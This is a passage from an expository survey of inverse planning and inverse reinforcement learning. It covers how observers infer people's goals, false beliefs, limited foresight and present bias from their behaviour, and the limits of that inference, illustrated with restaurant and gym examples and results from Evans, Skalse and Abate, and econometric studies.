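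All these tests gave the observer a short list of possible goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) removed the list from the block task, so the goal could be any of the 145 to 807 English words that the blocks could spell. Its observer proposes words by completing whatever is already on the table, then discards those that would make the latest move irrational. After *i* is placed on *n* and *k*, it may guess "pink", but it drops the guess if the next move puts *t* on top of *p*. The researchers designed the moves, and 100 people guessed the words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the observer's guesses and the people's was 0.33 to 0.36, compared with 0.31 for an observer that considered every word from the start. The difference is small, but the observer needed to track only two guesses at a time.

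### Mistakes in the goal, the plan and the action

If someone takes one step out of the door and turns back for her keys, she may just have stepped without thinking. If she gets as far as the bus stop, she probably forgot about the keys when she set out. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to explain why an observer should distinguish mistaken actions from mistaken plans. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of being a slip, one wrong step is unremarkable, but five in a row would happen once in 3.2 million attempts, whereas a single lapse in planning would explain all five.

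Their model adds two kinds of error to the limited planner. With a small probability, the person does something other than what she planned. She may also confuse her goal with a similar one for a while, as when someone who means to spell "pear" with blocks spells "paer" and then corrects it.

The researchers again designed the behaviour themselves, creating 16 animations for each of two tasks, and people judged the goals. The model's estimates correlated with people's average judgments at 0.87 in the gem maze (18 people) and 0.86 in the block task (27 people). When the blocks spelled "paer", people immediately recognised "pear" as the goal. The Boltzmann observer assigned higher probability to words such as "reap", which would take fewer moves to reach.

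When the only mistakes were slips, the Boltzmann observer matched people's judgments slightly better than the fuller model did. The Boltzmann observer also did well on poor plans in the block task, probably because the figure had to undo only one or two moves. The fuller model is most useful when a mistake lasts.

People could also infer goals without being able to explain the mistakes. In the block task, 70 per cent noticed that something had gone wrong when it had, but they correctly identified mistaken actions only 20 per cent of the time. An observer may need to do better than this to help, because someone who drops a block needs different help from someone who has planned badly.

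*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) applies the distinction between plans and movements to robots that learn from one to three demonstrations. A vision-language model proposes short computer programs to explain what the demonstrator intended, such as "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order". A planner then scores each program by how sensible the demonstration would be for someone with that intention.

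The score uses the Boltzmann formula at two levels, first for the choice of a general plan and then for the movements that carry it out. It judges a plan by

$$F=-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\text{average of } e^{-\beta\,\text{cost}} \text{ over sampled movements, counting failures as } 0\Big)$$

so a plan does well if there are many cheap ways to carry it out. With $\beta = 1$, a plan that works in 60 per cent of samples at a cost of 2 scores about 2.5, and lower is better. A plan that works in only 1 per cent of samples at a cost of 1 scores about 5.6. The demonstrator should prefer the first plan, although the second is cheaper when it works. Scoring the alternatives also helps to interpret detours. If someone moves a coaster before putting a mug on it, this suggests that she wanted the coaster moved only if putting the mug down directly would have been easier.

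People gave the demonstrations by remote control. In a simulated tabletop world, the robot completed new versions of spatial tasks 59 per cent of the time after three demonstrations, against 22 per cent for a version without the planner's scores. On a real robot arm, the method identified the intention in three of four long tasks, while the version without the scores identified none.

These results with human behaviour are good, but we can learn little from them about how far ahead the demonstrators had thought. The method doesn't model the demonstrator's search budget. It treats a bad plan as a random choice among the available plans, so it would still infer the wrong goals from someone who always overlooks the same problem.

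### Inferring how long someone thinks

The methods so far either fix the search settings in advance or tune them to match onlookers. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimate the search budget together with the reward. They describe someone who normally prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes for the blue star when the orange one is hard to find in a maze. The best route to the orange star has not become longer, so a Boltzmann observer predicts that she will still choose it. A limited search budget explains why she switches to the blue one.

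Their observer watches several groups of people who share a reward function $R_\theta$ but may think for different lengths of time. It looks for the reward parameters $\theta$ and the budget probabilities $w_i$ of each group $i$ that maximise

$$\sum_i\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\log\sum_{n}P(n\mid w_i)\,\pi(a\mid s;R_\theta,n)$$

where $D_i$ contains the group's observed actions and $\pi(a\mid s;R_\theta,n)$ is the chance that someone who stops after $n$ rounds of thinking chooses $a$. Running a separate search for every possible $n$ would be slow. The method therefore uses planners that improve their answer round by round and can stop at any time. On its way to round 20, such a planner also produces the answers for rounds 1 to 19, so the observer gets them at almost no extra cost.

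The first test used simulated agents in mazes with five exits. The agents had budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 search steps, which the method recovered almost perfectly. It predicted their next move correctly 44 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the estimated rewards, but some errors were unavoidable because the agents' moves were partly random. If Jacob and colleagues are right, the method can measure how far someone looks ahead and still be wrong about what she wants.

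The other two tests used the behaviour of real people. One covered almost 47,000 rounds of a game in which one player described a colour so that another could pick it out from three. In this game, a round of thinking means considering how the listener will understand a word. The estimated budgets suggested that speakers thought about the listener only when the colours were very similar, and that the least successful pairs never did. But estimating budgets hardly helped to identify which colour the speaker meant. The best version was right 84.0 per cent of the time, compared with 83.9 per cent for a Boltzmann version.

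In chess, the goal of winning is known, so the model only had to infer how far players had searched. Allowing for different search budgets improved the accuracy of move predictions only slightly, from 43.6 per cent with one fixed budget to 44.2 per cent. The inferred budgets rose with the time allowed per move, which suggests that they measure something like the amount of thinking. They also rose with the player's rating, but this is harder to interpret because the model evaluated positions in the same way for all players, so it could mistake a strong player's better judgment for a longer search.

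### Leaving things out of the scene

A driver who hits a patch of ice may have planned her route with care but without noticing the ice. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who first selects a set of objects $C$ to think about and then plans perfectly as if nothing else existed. They call this simplified picture a *construal*. The probability that she adopts it is

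$$P(C\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(V(s,\pi_C)-|C|+\sum_i\lambda_i\,\phi_i(s,C)\Big)$$

where $V(s,\pi_C)$ is the reward that the resulting plan would earn in the real world and $|C|$ is the number of objects, since each one takes effort to keep in mind. The last term represents habits of attention. For each type of object, $\phi_i$ counts how many $C$ contains, and $\lambda_i$ is positive if she tends to notice that type and negative if she tends to ignore it.

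If $\lambda$ for ice is −10, the driver has an even chance of noticing a patch when noticing it would improve her expected result by 11, which is 10 to overcome the habit plus 1 for the effort. In a small grid world, a simulated driver with this bias drove over a harmless patch but avoided one beside parked cars. When $\lambda$ was −100, she drove over both.

The formula assumes that people already tend to notice what matters. Working out exactly what matters would take the planning that a simplified picture is meant to avoid. The model can therefore only describe the picture that learned habits and quick impressions produce, not how a person arrives at it.

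Banerjee and colleagues tested whether an observer who ignores attention could explain the driver's behaviour by assuming she likes ice. They fitted a standard model with an extra reward for driving on ice and adjustable noise and discounting, but it couldn't reproduce the behaviour. The original driver crossed two patches about equally often, while the fitted one mostly crossed the first, moved more erratically and sometimes failed to reach her destination.

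They then tried to recover the habits of 1,000 simulated drivers from 125 trips each. The estimates were good for ice and traffic cones but poor for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers nearly always noticed parked cars, whatever their habits. As with the reward beyond the horizon, the observer can't learn a value that hardly affects behaviour.

A more realistic test used ten real traffic scenes from a dataset published by the self-driving car company Waymo. The other vehicles followed paths that real traffic had taken, but the driver under study was a neural network that could see only one other vehicle at a time. The researchers gave 215 simulated drivers different habits, such as paying attention to vehicles on a collision course, and reliably inferred these habits from 80 short drives, or about 12 minutes of driving.

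In all these recovery tests, the observer already knew the driver's reward function, and each driver represented the scene the same way throughout a trip. If a real driver passed too close to a cyclist, an observer would have to work out whether she hadn't seen the cyclist or didn't mind the risk. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring rewards and attention together, and testing on human drivers, to future work.

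## Inferring goals, beliefs and biases together

A person may have several of these failings at once, and an observer rarely knows which ones. Suppose a diner eats at a doughnut shop although another branch was closer to where she started. She may have given in to temptation on the way somewhere else, thought the closer branch was shut, or preferred the branch she went to. Evans and colleagues model false beliefs and time inconsistency in one planner, so the observer can weigh these explanations while inferring what she wants.

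### Five unknowns in one planner

Their demonstrator is a tuple of five unknowns, $\theta=(b_0,R,m,k,\beta)$: her initial belief about the world, her reward function, her planner type, her discount rate and her noise level. The planner type $m$ is consistent, naive or sophisticated, where a naive planner doesn't foresee her changes of mind and a sophisticated one does. The value of an action combines the formulas for beliefs and discounting:

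$$Q_d(b,x,a)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim b}\Big[\frac{R(x,y,a)}{1+kd}+\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{d+1}(b',x',a')\big]\Big]$$

As before, $y$ is a way the world might be, $d$ is the imagined delay, and her planner type determines how she predicts her next action $a'$. $b'$ is her belief $b$ updated on what she may learn on the way. The separate models are special cases of this one. If $k$ is zero, only false beliefs remain, and if $b$ puts all its weight on the true world, only time inconsistency remains.

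The observer then infers all five unknowns from her actions:

$$P(\theta\mid a_{1:T})\;\propto\;P(b_0)\,P(R)\,P(m)\,P(k)\,P(\beta)\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(a_t\mid b_t,x_t,R,m,k,\beta)$$

The five uniform priors are independent, which is simple but assumes that a person's false beliefs are unrelated to how she thinks. Zhu and colleagues connect the two with an observer that estimates how limited a person's memory is and works out which false beliefs would follow from what she has forgotten. They test it on navigation in a T-shaped maze.

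### The person as a program

Evans and colleagues wrote their planner in WebPPL, a small language embedded in JavaScript. Goodman and Stuhlmüller explain how it works in *The Design and Implementation of Probabilistic Programming Languages*. A probabilistic program makes random choices as it runs, and an inference procedure works out which choices would have led to a given output.

The planner consists of two short functions that call each other. The first takes a state and an imagined delay and returns the probability of each action. To calculate each action's value, it calls the second, which adds the discounted reward to the value of what happens next. The second function predicts the person's next action by calling the first with the delay increased by one. Resetting the delay to zero in that call turns a naive planner into a sophisticated one.

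The group used the same approach for other failings. In one of Evans and colleagues' examples, a hiker named John chooses between a short peak and a more spectacular tall one that carries a small risk of disaster. He estimates the value of the tall peak by imagining a few climbs and averaging the results. Suppose the short peak is worth 50 to him, a disaster is worth −10,000 and its probability is 1 per cent. A planner who calculated the risk exactly would choose the tall peak only if it were worth more than about 152. If John imagines ten climbs, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none ends in disaster, and he then chooses the tall peak if it is worth anything over 50. An observer who allows for this way of planning has less reason to infer from John's choice that he values the tall peak highly.

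In another example, someone promises to comment on a friend's paper and then does nothing for the remaining seven days. Doing the work has a utility of −1 for her, and she then gains $R$ for every day left before the deadline. Each day the promise is outstanding also has a tiny negative utility, so a consistent planner without noise would never promise and then stall, but a naive planner might. With $k = 1$ and $R = 0.8$, putting the work off until tomorrow seems to save her 0.5 and lose her only 0.4, so she puts it off every day, although helping straight away would have been worth 3.8 in total. An observer who assumed consistent planning inferred that she placed a low value on helping and that her choices were very noisy. An observer who also considered naive planning inferred a higher, but still low, value. Considering consistent planning is still sensible because Chebolu and Dayan (2024),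 in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, found that good planning can also look like procrastination.

### Why exact inference doesn't scale

Evans and colleagues invert the program by trying every combination on a grid of values. The program stores intermediate results so that it doesn't repeat work. Someone who can move in four directions for 12 steps has 16.8 million possible sequences of moves, but on a map of 50 squares the program only has to evaluate 600 combinations of square and delay. Trying every combination avoids sampling error, so the answer is exact for the chosen grid.

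Each new unknown multiplies the number of combinations the observer has to consider. Suppose there are four restaurants, each with two utilities, and the diner may be wrong about whether two of them are open. Together with her discount rate and noise level, that makes 12 numbers. With ten values for each number and three planner types, there are more than two trillion combinations. At a million per second, the observer would need 24 days to check them all for a single trip to lunch.

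The observer must also solve a planning problem for each of these people. As Rawat and Rust explain, a grid with $N$ points in each of $d$ dimensions has $N^d$ states. If a driver's position and speed each have two dimensions, 100 points per dimension give 100 million states. When the states and choices are continuous, no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case.

Beliefs multiply quickly as well. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) still uses exact inference over goals and beliefs, but it allows only beliefs that divide probability into $j$ equal units and share them among $n$ possible worlds. The number of such beliefs is

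$$\binom{n+j-1}{j}$$

which is 220 for three units and ten worlds, and 92,378 for ten units and ten worlds. With three units, the observer can represent that someone thinks a key is more likely to be in box 1 than in box 2, but not that she is 90 per cent sure.

Other methods use approximations. *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents* (2017) models people with randomised route planners and estimates the probability of a path by sampling, as the particle filter in the last section does. Banerjee and colleagues calculated their drivers' attention habits exactly in the small grid world, but for real traffic scenes they used one pre-trained neural network instead of computing a new plan for every simplified picture of the road. *AutoToM* (2025) reduces the number of unknowns instead. It proposes a model for each question and adjusts it automatically, so nobody has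 to write one by hand. However, the observer can't discover a false belief or bias that the proposed model leaves out.

### The restaurant grid

Evans and colleagues' main example is a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. In one episode, a diner takes the shortest route towards the café but stops to eat at the farther doughnut branch, which is on the way. In the other, she reaches the café by a longer route that avoids that branch.

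A simplified version with invented distances shows what we can infer from each walk. Suppose the closer doughnut branch is 5 steps from the start, the farther one 6 and the café 8. The direct route to the café passes a corner where doughnuts are 1 step away and the café is 3. A 10-step detour reaches the café while avoiding both branches. Doughnuts are worth 5, the café is worth $C$, and $k = 1$.

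At the start, the naive diner compares $C/9$ for the café with $5/6$ for the closer doughnuts, so she sets out for the café if $C$ is above 7.5. At the corner she compares $C/4$ with $5/2$ and gives in if $C$ is below 10. Her path therefore implies that $C$ is between 7.5 and 10. The sophisticated diner foresees that she would give in if $C$ is below 10, so she compares the detour, at $C/11$, with the closer doughnuts and takes the detour if $C$ is between about 9.2 and 10. If $C$ is above 10, she knows that she can resist and walks straight to the café.

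These limits depend on the discount rate. At $k = 2$, the detour implies that $C$ is between 9.5 and 11.7, and if $k$ is below 0.6, no value of $C$ explains it. The observer therefore can't estimate her taste for the café separately from her impatience. Evans and colleagues found the same link in their full model, which also splits each restaurant's utility into one part received on arrival and another received a step later, so that a doughnut can be tempting now and disappointing afterwards.

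Both walks have rival explanations. One is that her choices are very noisy. The others correspond to specific conditions in the model:

| Explanation | Condition |
|---|---|
| She didn't know that the closer doughnut branch was open | She gives it a probability of less than 0.15 of being open |
| She was heading for the noodle shop and didn't know it was shut | She gives it a probability of more than 0.85 of being open |
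| She likes the farther doughnut branch better | Its utility is higher than the closer one's |
| She gave in to temptation, or avoided it | She is a naive or a sophisticated planner |

The observer scores an explanation by averaging the probability of the walk over all possible values of the other unknowns. An explanation gets a low score if it makes the observed walk likely for only a narrow range of utilities.

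In the simplified map, suppose $C$ could be anything from 0 to 20 and there is almost no noise. Naive planning explains the stop for doughnuts over 12.5 per cent of that range. A consistent planner who thinks the closer branch is shut would go to the farther one whenever $C$ is below 5, which is 25 per cent of the range, so this explanation scores twice as high. The difference is larger for the detour, which sophisticated planning explains over only 4 per cent of the range. Suppose the noodle shop is on the detour and its value is equally uncertain. A false belief that it is open then explains the walk whenever she likes noodles best and the café second, which is 28 per cent of the combinations of the two values.

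These scores don't include how common each explanation is. If few people are wrong about opening hours, the observer should reduce the score for false beliefs. Further behaviour can also change the ranking. A diner who has twice gone straight to the café probably doesn't prefer doughnuts, so a mistake about the closer branch no longer explains why she ate them.

### Three experiments with human judges

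Evans and colleagues tested whether people explain these walks in similar ways. In the first experiment, 120 people in two groups saw one walk each. They knew that the diner had accurate information and had already seen her go to the café twice. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation was rated highest for the first walk, and avoiding temptation was rated highest for the second. People in a pilot study had often written these explanations themselves, so the idea of temptation didn't come from the researchers. But the earlier visits had already suggested that she preferred the café, so this experiment tested how people explain a lapse more than how they infer a preference.

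In the second experiment, participants weren't told what the diner liked or knew, and they wrote their own explanations. There were 31 participants for the first walk and 40 for the second. The researchers sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and "other". The model and the participants agreed on the top three categories for both walks. This is a fairly weak test, since with four categories it means only that "other" came last. The model scored false beliefs and preferences higher than time inconsistency, because time inconsistency explains the walks only for a narrow range of utilities.

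In the third experiment, 50 people judged the diner's preference directly after seeing three episodes, in which she ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by the detour. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 54 per cent of participants agreed. Evans and colleagues report a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 percentage points either way, or 47 to 61 per cent. This range includes 50 per cent, so the experiment doesn't show that most people infer a preference for the café. The margin also looks too small, because 7 points is one standard error for 50 yes-or-no answers, and a 95 per cent interval would be about 14 points either way. If people had answered by tossing a coin, at least 27 of the 50 would have chosen the café about a third of the time.

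The closeness of the two figures is also less impressive than it looks, because 54 per cent is a share of people and 59 per cent is a degree of confidence. If every participant had been 59 per cent confident in the café and had named the option they thought more likely, all of them would have named the café.

The result is better evidence against the simpler theory that people assume someone prefers whatever she chooses most often. If that were true, nearly everyone should have answered doughnuts, but about half didn't. A version of the model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts, but it had to treat the café visit as noise, which made its predictions of her future choices very uncertain.

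The model's figure depends on how much noise the observer expects. Evans and colleagues report that it rises above 0.59 as they reduce the prior probability of high noise. For example, suppose the three episodes have a probability of 1 per cent if she is time-inconsistent and prefers the café. If she prefers doughnuts, suppose the probability is 2 per cent with high noise and practically zero with low noise. Starting from even odds, an observer ends up 59 per cent confident that she prefers the café if they give high noise a 35 per cent chance, and 83 per cent confident if they give it a 10 per cent chance.

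### Human judgement as a yardstick

The diner, like the figures in the maze and food-truck studies, was invented, so she had no real preference for the model to get right or wrong. Agreement with participants shows that the model reasons somewhat as people do in everyday life, which is the right test for a theory of how people interpret each other's behavior. Jern, Lucas and Kemp, in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, treat people's judgments as what a model should explain. The same judgments can show that a model finds someone's true goal only if we also assume that people are good at finding it.

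They may well be good at it when someone is choosing lunch, as Evans and colleagues assume. But participants also have background knowledge that the model doesn't include. Many people see doughnuts as a temptation and vegetarian food as virtuous, and might infer a struggle with temptation from the restaurants' names alone. Calling the restaurants A and B would have shown how much the routes contributed. Human judgements are probably also a weaker standard for biases than for goals, since people in the block-spelling study were much better at recognising the goal than the mistake.

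A stronger test would use real people whose goals the researchers know independently. The last section described two studies with such participants, the small test of plan search by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues and the colour game that Jacob and colleagues analysed. Neither study involved time inconsistency or false beliefs about the world, so neither tested the combination in the restaurant model.

In a larger recent study, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) inferred rewards and foresight together from recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their model contains several planners that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps, from 2 to 10 on the road and from 12 to 24 on the highway. Each planner uses a learned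 estimate for anything later. Another network sets each planner's weight in each situation, so the modelled person can look less far ahead when a car is close.

On episodes held out of training, the model's top prediction of a person's next action was right 65 per cent of the time for pedestrians and 72 per cent for drivers. A standard method that assumes unlimited foresight was right 55 and 63 per cent of the time. But a network that copied people's actions without inferring any reward did better than both, at 69 and 79 per cent.

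Modelling foresight in these games improved the forecasts much more than it changed the inferred rewards, which differed only slightly. The new model's rewards correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, almost as closely as the results of two training runs of the same method. Both games had scoring rules that rewarded pedestrians for progress and drivers for speed, which gives at least a rough idea of the players' goals. But Kim and colleagues judged their model by its predictions and by whether the inferred foresight matched personality questionnaires.

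The questionnaire results were mixed. Pedestrians whose foresight varied more between situations reported less anxiety (a correlation of −0.30), but this was no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for how well people had scored. Among drivers, impulsiveness correlated at 0.42 with how much further ahead they seemed to look when another car was close, again allowing for score. But this measure of foresight had reliabilities of only 0.17 to 0.28 between training runs, so it is uncertain how well it describes any individual driver.

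## What stays undetermined when the bias model is right

Scarce data and slow computation limit all the methods described so far. Even without these limits, an observer may be unable to work out what a person wants. Suppose the observer knows exactly how she plans, including her discount function, her noise level and whether she foresees her changes of mind, and has watched her often enough to know the probability of every action in every situation. Several reward functions can still produce the same probabilities. When they do, the reward function is *partially identifiable*, which means the observer can rule out some candidates but cannot separate the rest with any amount of further data of the same kind.

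Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that we should expect this ambiguity, since people can do the same thing for different reasons. It hardly matters to an engineer who only wants a robot to copy a demonstration, but it matters to someone who wants to help the demonstrator.

### Two women at the gym

Let Ann be the naive planner from the earlier gym example. She discounts by $1/(1+t)$, and her rewards are −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising and +30 for the later benefits. Beth plans the same way, but her rewards are 1, −1 and 0, so she likes having a membership, slightly dislikes exercise and gets nothing from it afterwards. Going home is worth 0 to both.

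| Value compared with going home | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Exercising, judged at the gym | −16 + 30/2 = −1 | −1 + 0/2 = −1 |
| Best plan for after buying, judged at the start | exercise: −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 | go home: 0 |
| Buying, judged at the start | −1 + 2 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Buying and exercising, without discounting | −1 − 16 + 30 = 13 | 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 |
| Buying and going home, without discounting | −1 | 1 |

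The women's choices are determined by the first and third rows, which are the same for both, so in the Boltzmann model they behave identically at every noise level. With $\beta = 1$, each buys the membership 73 per cent of the time and, once she has it, goes home 73 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 3$, both figures are 95 per cent.

Without discounting, however, both should buy the membership, but Ann should exercise and Beth should go home. A helper who mistook Ann for Beth would leave Ann with −1 instead of 13.

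The problem remains if the helper instead adopts the judgment each woman makes at the start, with her own discount function, because at that point Ann thinks the best plan is to exercise and Beth thinks it is to go home. The observer can be sure only of how each woman judges the workout at the gym door, and many people would trust that judgment least.

Ann and Beth are two members of a large family. For any benefit $E$, a naive planner behaves as they do if

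$$\text{exercise}=-1-\frac{E}{2},\qquad \text{buy}=1-\max\Big(0,\ \frac{E}{12}-\frac12\Big)$$

Without discounting, exercise is the best choice for every member of this family with $E$ above 2. In the earlier version of the example, the observer could narrow down $E$ because it knew the fee and the effort. If it knows the exact choice probabilities, it needs only one of the two, a fee of −1 or an effort of −16, to work out that $E$ is exactly 30.

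A similar problem arises if Ann is sophisticated and foresees that she would skip the workout. Buying would then be worth −1 to her, and she would behave exactly like Carol, another sophisticated planner, whose rewards are −1, −1 and 0. Yet without discounting, Ann should exercise and Carol should stay at home. Knowing the fee no longer helps, because the observer can already infer it from how often each woman buys. The observer would need to know the effort instead.

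These calculations use Skalse and Abate's version of the planners, who choose noisily but expect their later choices to be free of noise. In Evans and colleagues' version, the planners expect their later choices to be noisy too. Beth's reward for buying would then have to be about 0.95 instead of 1 for her to match Ann at $\beta = 1$, and it would change with the noise level. The ambiguity would remain, because the observer is assumed to know the noise level, and at each level some reward for buying makes Beth match Ann.

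### Potential shaping

The ambiguity has a precise form, called *potential shaping*. Two reward functions differ by potential shaping if the values they give to actions differ only by an amount $\Phi(s)$ that depends on the state and not on the action:

$$Q_2(s,a)=Q_1(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from every value multiplies the numerator and denominator of the Boltzmann formula by the same factor, $e^{-\beta\Phi(s)}$, so the probabilities stay the same. Any other change to the values would change the probabilities. The observer can therefore learn how much better one action is than another in a given state, but not how good the state is.

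This is mostly harmless for someone who doesn't discount. Suppose a consistent woman has Ann's rewards of −1, −16 and 30. She would act the same way if her rewards were −1, 14 and 0, which move the 30 units from the benefits to the workout itself. The observer can't tell whether she enjoys exercising or its results. But in both cases exercise is worth 14 more to her than leaving the gym, so a helper who also doesn't discount would give her the same advice.

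For a naive planner, moving a reward from one moment to another requires different adjustments at each step, because the reward's relative weight changes as she gets closer to it. Skalse and Abate, in their work on non-exponential discounting, define *naive* and *sophisticated potential shaping* by substituting the values each type of planner calculates into the equation above. They prove that, for any choice of $\Phi$, some reward function satisfies the equation.

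The proof works backwards from the last step, and the same procedure turns Ann's rewards into Beth's. We first subtract 30 from the benefits. This makes exercising worth 15 less when Ann judges it at the gym, so we add 15 to its reward to bring its value back to −1. At the start, her best plan for after buying was to exercise, worth 2, but now it is to go home, worth 0, so we add 2 to the reward for buying. In the equation, $\Phi$ is 30 in the state where she enjoys the benefits and 0 everywhere else.

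Skalse and Abate's central result is that the behaviour of a naive Boltzmann planner determines her reward function up to naive potential shaping, and that of a sophisticated one determines it up to sophisticated potential shaping. The gym example has five rewards, counting one for going home from each place, and three states in which $\Phi$ can take any value, so even unlimited data can reveal only two independent facts about what she wants, one for each choice she makes. Larger problems also have one free number for every state.

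The result requires that every episode end within a fixed number of steps, whatever the person does, because the proof starts from the last step. It also doesn't cover resolute planners, because their values depend on time as well as state, and a reward function in this framework can't depend on time. For some choices of $\Phi$, there may be no reward function that fits, so a resolute planner's behaviour could leave the reward less ambiguous, though Skalse and Abate don't establish how much less.

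### When the helper weighs delays differently

Skalse and Abate use a trick that works in almost any environment to show that the two gym-goers are a typical case.

Suppose Ann gets a bonus of $x$ for buying the membership and a penalty of $2x$ for whatever she then does at the gym, including going home. The penalty comes one step later, so at the start she counts it at half its value, and it exactly cancels the bonus. At the gym, the penalty applies to both options and doesn't affect her choice. Her behaviour is therefore the same for every $x$. Without discounting, though, the penalty is twice the bonus, so buying and exercising is worth $13 - x$. If $x$ is above 13, she should stay at home.

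For a general discount function $d_1$, the charge that cancels the gift is $x/d_1(1)$, where $d_1(1)$ is the weight of a reward one step away. If the helper uses another discount function $d_2$, what remains of the gift after the charge is

$$x-d_2(1)\,\frac{x}{d_1(1)}=x\left(1-\frac{d_2(1)}{d_1(1)}\right)$$

This is zero only if the two functions have the same value at the first step. (An immediate reward always has a weight of 1, so $d(1)$ is also the ratio of the first two weights.) If they differ there, a large enough positive or negative $x$ changes the helper's best action. The theorem is that, when they differ, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but a different best policy under exponential discounting. It holds for naive, sophisticated and resolute planners, in any environment with finite episodes where the person's choices affect the chance of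 reaching at least one non-terminal state.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An exponential discounter with $\gamma = 0.5$ agrees with Ann's discount function about the first step, so the theorem doesn't apply. Yet under this discounting Ann should stay at home and Beth should still buy the membership. The two functions differ at the second step, which the exponential discounter weights by 1/4 and Ann by 1/3. A companion theorem shows that if two discount functions differ at any delay short enough to occur, the same problem arises in at least one environment. That environment has a fork where one road ends at once and the other continues. Adding $x$ to the short road and $x/d_1(t)$ to a point $t$ steps along the other leaves the observed person's choice unchanged, but not that of someone who weighs delay $t$ differently.

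Skalse and Abate's definition of a discount function also covers functions that equal 1 up to some horizon and 0 beyond it, so their results apply to some of the short-sighted planners in the section on limited planning. The observer who can't learn the value of a reward beyond the horizon faces an extreme form of the same ambiguity.

Some twins are less plausible than others. With $x = 20$, Ann's twin would have a reward of 19 for buying a membership and −40 for walking out of the gym. Most people would find those numbers absurd, and an observer with a sensible prior would give them little weight. Beth is a more serious problem because her rewards are ordinary. The theorems concern what an observer can infer from behaviour alone, and in Beth's case the observer has to rely on the prior for the rest.

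Watching the same person in a second environment is often better than relying on a prior. Suppose the benefits of exercise arrive one step later. At the gym, exercising is now worth $-16 + 30/3 = -6$ to Ann but still −1 to Beth. With $\beta = 1$, Ann exercises on about 1 in 400 visits and Beth on 27 per cent. The observer has to assume that only the delay has changed and that both women feel as they did before about everything else. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 result by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that combining environments reduces the ambiguity for exponential discounters.

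### Economists and the unknown discount function

Economists who study field data usually have to estimate the discount function as well as the rewards, which makes the problem worse. Beth would behave the same way under any discount function, or with no discounting at all, because she never expects to exercise and would get nothing from it later. An observer who doesn't know how Ann discounts therefore can't tell her apart from a time-consistent woman with Beth's rewards. Ann's wasted membership was a clear sign of time inconsistency only because the observer knew that she disliked paying the fee.

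Sophisticated planners with quasi-hyperbolic discounting have two discounting parameters: $b$, the penalty on everything that isn't immediate, and $\delta$, the long-run discount factor. For any values of $b$ and $\delta$, exactly one set of utilities fits the observed choice probabilities perfectly, so extra data on the same choices can't show that the values are wrong. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) establishes this by extending the general result for consistent planners from John Rust (1994) and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002).

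The proof again works backwards. In the last period there is no future, so the choice probabilities give the utilities directly. In the period before, the economist subtracts the discounted value of the future, which is now known, and treats what is left as the utility of that period. Any error in the assumed patience therefore causes an error in the utilities inferred this way.

Even this result relies on setting the utility of one option to zero in every state. Economists do this routinely, and in the gym example that option is going home. Abbring and colleagues point out that the choice data can't test this assumption, although it affects the model's predictions about many policy changes.

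### Changing the future while holding the present fixed

The usual remedy is an *exclusion restriction*. The economist finds two situations in which an option feels the same today but has different consequences later, and assumes that any difference in behaviour reflects how much the person cares about the future.

Suppose a gym offers some members a bonus worth 4 units next month if they exercise today, and nothing else about the session changes. With $\beta = 1$ and no further decisions to make, the bonus raises the log-odds that a member exercises by $4b\delta$. If the increase is 2, then $b\delta = 0.5$. The member may be present-biased, with $b = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$, or consistent but impatient, with $b = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$. More bonuses paid next month would only measure the same product again. The same bonus paid in two months would separate the two explanations, because it raises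 the log-odds by $4b\delta^2$, which is 2 for the present-biased member and 1 for the consistent one.

In most real problems people also make decisions in between, and a sophisticated person takes into account that her later selves will be present-biased. The equations for $b$ and $\delta$ then become polynomial and can have several solutions. Abbring and colleagues prove that two exclusion restrictions usually leave a finite number of solutions. If there are ten periods and the restrictions apply to the first two, there can be up to 72 pairs of $b$ and $\delta$, each with its own set of utilities. Further restrictions can reduce the number. In a three-period example, two restrictions leave only one pair.

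This argument depends on the person being sophisticated. Someone who is partly naive has a third unknown, the $b$ that she expects to have in future. Abbring and colleagues report that Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi showed how to identify all three in a three-period model under particular restrictions, and used it to study demand for insecticide-treated bed nets. Daljord, Nekipelov and Park did not assume a formula for the discount function, in problems where one of the actions permanently ends the decision process.

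### Mammograms and a faulty count of equations

Fang and Wang (2015), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied exclusion restrictions to women's decisions about whether to have a mammogram. They wanted to know how far present bias and naivety influence these decisions, so they had to estimate both, along with the standard discount factor. A family history of cancer might serve as an exclusion restriction if it changed the future benefit of a scan but not how unpleasant the scan is.

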